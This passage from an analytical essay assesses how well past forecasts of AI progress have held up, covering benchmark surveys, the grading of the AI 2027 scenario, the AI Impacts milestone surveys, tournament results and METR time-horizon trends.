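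Firms' plans may predict AI adoption over the next few months better than past growth does. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June matched those plans. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% planned to use it within six months, which also fits the adoption rate in July. But these plans don't measure how much firms will gain from using AI.

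At least in software, bottlenecks have recently offset a growing share of the gains from AI. Whether that continues depends on which abilities improve next. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding suggests that human review will remain a constraint for a while. If judgement caught up, the gains in software could grow quickly even if coding did not improve. Software may also be a poor guide to other work, since it is by far the most advanced use of generative AI. Hospitals and building sites have different slow steps, and AI may be unable to help with them at all.

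Complementary investment means everything else a business must pay for to benefit from a technology, such as training, new procedures and reliable data. The need for this investment delayed the gains from electric motors. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, 86% of whom used AI but only 15% of whom had fully integrated it into their core operations. About three quarters of the users had no formal policy on how employees should use it. All the respondents had taken part in a Goldman Sachs business programme, so they are probably keener on new technology than most owners.

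If most firms have yet to make these investments, AI's effect on the economy could grow for years even if the models don't improve. A forecaster who uses the ratio of today's small effects to today's abilities to predict the effects of future models would be treating a delay as permanent. But the investments may never pay off for many firms, and in 2026 there is little evidence to distinguish those firms from ones that are merely slow.

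## How forecasts based on past progress have turned out

It is too early to check most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, but many shorter-term forecasts have reached their target dates. Most of these were made one to three years ahead and were about things people were already measuring, especially benchmark scores.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI, surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. The respondents probably expected faster progress than most people do, since half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

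Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. The table uses o3's score as the starting value where there was one, because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering.

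| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Epoch AI considers the median forecast basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and wrong on Cybench. The forecasts look less accurate when their errors are compared with the gains in the last column. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast missed by 7 points, while a forecast of no progress would have missed by only 9. Faulty tasks in the test may have kept scores below about 84%, which could explain part of the miss.

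Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 81% of these ranges contained the outcome across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for the revenue of AI companies.

The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an outdated number for OpenAI and should have been about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. They had extended a trend, but growth sped up and revenue rose almost fivefold.

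They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They show no sign of skill, though three questions are too few to prove a lack of it.

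The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped design the following year's survey, wrote in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the benchmark results would "naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected it after 2030 did as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results don't favour either group.

Timing affected the rankings too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3. On FrontierMath, the median forecast from before o3 was about 30% too low, and the median from afterwards was about 10% too high.

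### A scenario and its changing grade

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, the project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score rose only to 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon matched a typical run of the group's forecasting model but was a third slower than the curve the group had originally published, which contained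 an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computation, which was mostly on pace. To keep computation from dominating, the group averaged across categories and got 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. At 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, they would run from about May 2027 to July 2028.

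By August, the grade had risen to 70–90%, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI may have caught up somewhat with the predictions, but the group had also changed which predictions it graded. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which probably raised the grade, and the computation predictions for late 2025, which probably lowered it. The rise is therefore not a clean measure of how much AI progress sped up.

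Changing an estimate of the past can also change a forecast's grade. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17% mainly because the group now thought AI had helped less at the start than it had believed when it wrote the scenario. Suppose forecasters expect research to go from 1.2 times its normal speed to 1.5 times. It reaches 1.25, and they then decide that it started at 1.1. The speed-up has grown by 0.15, half of what they expected, but measured from their old starting point it has grown by only 0.05, or 17%. The 50% figure is a better grade for the rate of growth they forecast, and the 17% figure is a better grade for how close they came to the level.

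The scenario described the events of 2025 mostly accurately. In it, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and coding agents began to change programmers' work, as they did in reality. It was less accurate about politics and public opinion. It has China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened, and the group considers the forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error.

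The AI Futures Project graded its own work, and outsiders may judge it more harshly. Naam argues from data on real research tasks at OpenAI that the length of tasks AI can do is falling further behind the *AI 2027* forecast. Actual progress could therefore be close to the scenario's schedule on revenue and benchmarks but well behind it on the work that is supposed to drive the scenario's later events.

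### Milestones and dates from AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys offer a longer record. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue, and saw no consistent bias. His table seems to show seven or eight late ones, depending on whether half a year counts as late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost certain that AI would beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, but it had not.

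AI Impacts asked the same questions again in summer 2022, mostly of different researchers, and their forecasts look much worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast and eight of them outside the 90% range. It had reached some of them before the survey. The researchers expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

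But the count of nine early milestones and no late ones isn't a fair measure of bias, because the earliest median date in the second survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. Alexander also counted two milestones as achieved when he graded the first survey but not when he graded the second. By the stricter standard, the first survey had four early milestones instead of six.

The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would learn to do tasks. The correlation between how soon they expected AI to do a task and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2. Alexander suspects that people partly choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. The two surveys were six years apart, so someone who said "ten years" both times would have moved their date back by six years. The median date for a milestone moved back by three years, halfway between that and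 no change.

All three surveys also asked about human-level AI, once in terms of tasks and once in terms of occupations. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers. In the year after the 2022 survey, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Yet the dates for the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The news seems to have changed researchers' general expectations more than their views on particular tasks.

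Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect than that year's news, although the two goals are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues suggest some possible reasons besides the wording. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs. Some people may also have thought about when companies would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only what would be feasible.

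Forecasts varied with the format of the question, even when the definitions were identical. Researchers who were asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task typically chose one 17 years away. Those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. If machines reach that level around 2040, the first group's forecasts will seem very accurate and the second group's far too cautious, although both groups came from the same population.

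Some of the 2023 forecasts already look much too slow. The researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August 2026. It was less clear whether they could write the papers without help.

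### Extending a trend or using judgement

Most forecasters do some of both, so it is hard to say which works better. A 2022 tournament allows a more direct comparison. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, and 38 of their 172 questions have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to AI results that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

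| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate every technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

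Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is good evidence for starting a forecast from the current trend, though the rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

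Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low when people departed from the trend. Epoch AI thinks that some people forecasting Cybench scores ignored past scores and argued only that the tasks were hard. In late 2025, experts on another Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The experts' 2026 forecast was therefore too low by about three problems, a smaller error than the four-year gap suggests.

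The choice of trend matters more with METR's time horizon. In April 2026, a model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what length of task a model could complete at that rate by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

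The experts' forecast was close to METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 204 days, which would raise 1.5 hours to 3.6 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every four months would raise it to 6.4 hours. So the panel could have extended the long-run trend and still underestimated progress.

The experts' longer forecast fell well below either trend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. From METR's figure in May, reaching that length takes only 1.4 more doublings, or about nine months at the long-run rate. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but it would have to begin almost immediately for their forecast to be right.

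People who follow these measurements closely have also been too cautious. In 2025, Greenblatt predicted that METR's horizon would double about every 170 days over the next two years, or grow about 4.4-fold a year, as the blogger jessicata recorded. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, or almost 11-fold growth a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

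For most real-world effects, forecasters have no long data series to extend and must rely on judgement. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year in five areas, with an easy and a hard task in each. By August, AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, having solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It was roughly on track in practical organisation. Nobody had clearly documented an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding with 100 guests was still far out of reach. The author's overall impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted.

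In October, Todd (2026) published a broader comparison covering the previous 18 months, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were the most pessimistic, while AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd's own figures for a "continuation of trend" were also too low. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

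These results support using a recent trend to forecast next year's benchmark scores and revenue, with a wide range in case growth speeds up or slows down. They are much less useful for forecasting unemployment, public opinion or government policy, because these depend on how people respond to AI, which is hard to predict from a trend in its abilities.

### Weaknesses of the record

Many of the outcomes are closely related, because the same few companies produced the best scores on all five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, and models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. If a leading developer had released a much better or worse model that year, most of the forecasts would have been wrong together. So although the survey's 421 participants give a good estimate of what people expected, their forecasts provide only a few independent tests of whether they could foresee AI progress.

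Forecasters also tend to choose questions that are easy to score. Planned Obsolescence chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this also makes them easier for AI. Trend data exist for similar tasks because researchers can measure performance on them. A forecasting record built from such questions probably makes AI progress look faster and more predictable than it is in messier work.

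The choice of forecasters can create the opposite impression. jessicata, who collects public predictions each year, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. However, jessicata points out that people who publish predictions for the near future are more likely to expect something impressive. Surveys that ask everyone the same question avoid much of this bias.

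Some of the tests changed before anyone could score the forecasts. An update in July 2025 altered most OSWorld tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live information from the web. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it rates, so nobody could settle the survey's question about it. FrontierMath's starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI, but its final score came from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had measured 18.7% for the model behind OpenAI's score, so by its measurements the score rose by 22 points, not 17. The median forecast was almost exactly right, but it might have been different if respondents had seen the lower starting score.

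Grading forecasts also involves judgement. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded ten of its own predictions from the previous year as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% or 70%, depending on whether partial hits count.

### What this means for forecasts of a decade or more

Hardly any ten-year forecasts of modern AI have resolved, and even a two-year-old forecast can be hard to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates eight major predictions from the series that includes *From GPT-4 to AGI*: three as on track, one as wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade.

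A long-range forecast's assumptions can be checked before its outcome is known. Ajeya Cotra forecast human-level AI from the computation it might need, the price of computation, the money developers would spend and the improvement of algorithms. Scott Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra's figures for spending and the price of computation were close, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. The 30% estimate came mainly from one paper about a relatively easy task, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

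Algorithms that improve by 200% a year are 2.3 times as efficient after one year as algorithms that improve by 30% a year, and more than 4,000 times as efficient after ten years. An error in the rate of improvement that looks tolerable in a one-year forecast can therefore ruin a ten-year one, even if every other assumption is right. Checking each assumption separately at least shows which one to correct.

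Forecasting accurately over a year or two is also weak evidence that someone's long-range views are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with participants' beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. Participants who foresaw more of AI's progress may still understand its later course better, but the tournament data don't show it.

Long-range forecasts can also change quickly. Kokotajlo moved his expected dates later during 2025, and in February 2026 his median for fully automated coding was 2029. In November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI's help, although Anthropic had withheld the most important evidence from the public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's response that an "intelligence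 explosion" now seemed likely in 2027 "after all". Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers such revisions broadly right but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier. These large revisions may be sensible responses to new evidence, but anyone planning for the next decade should expect more of them.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.
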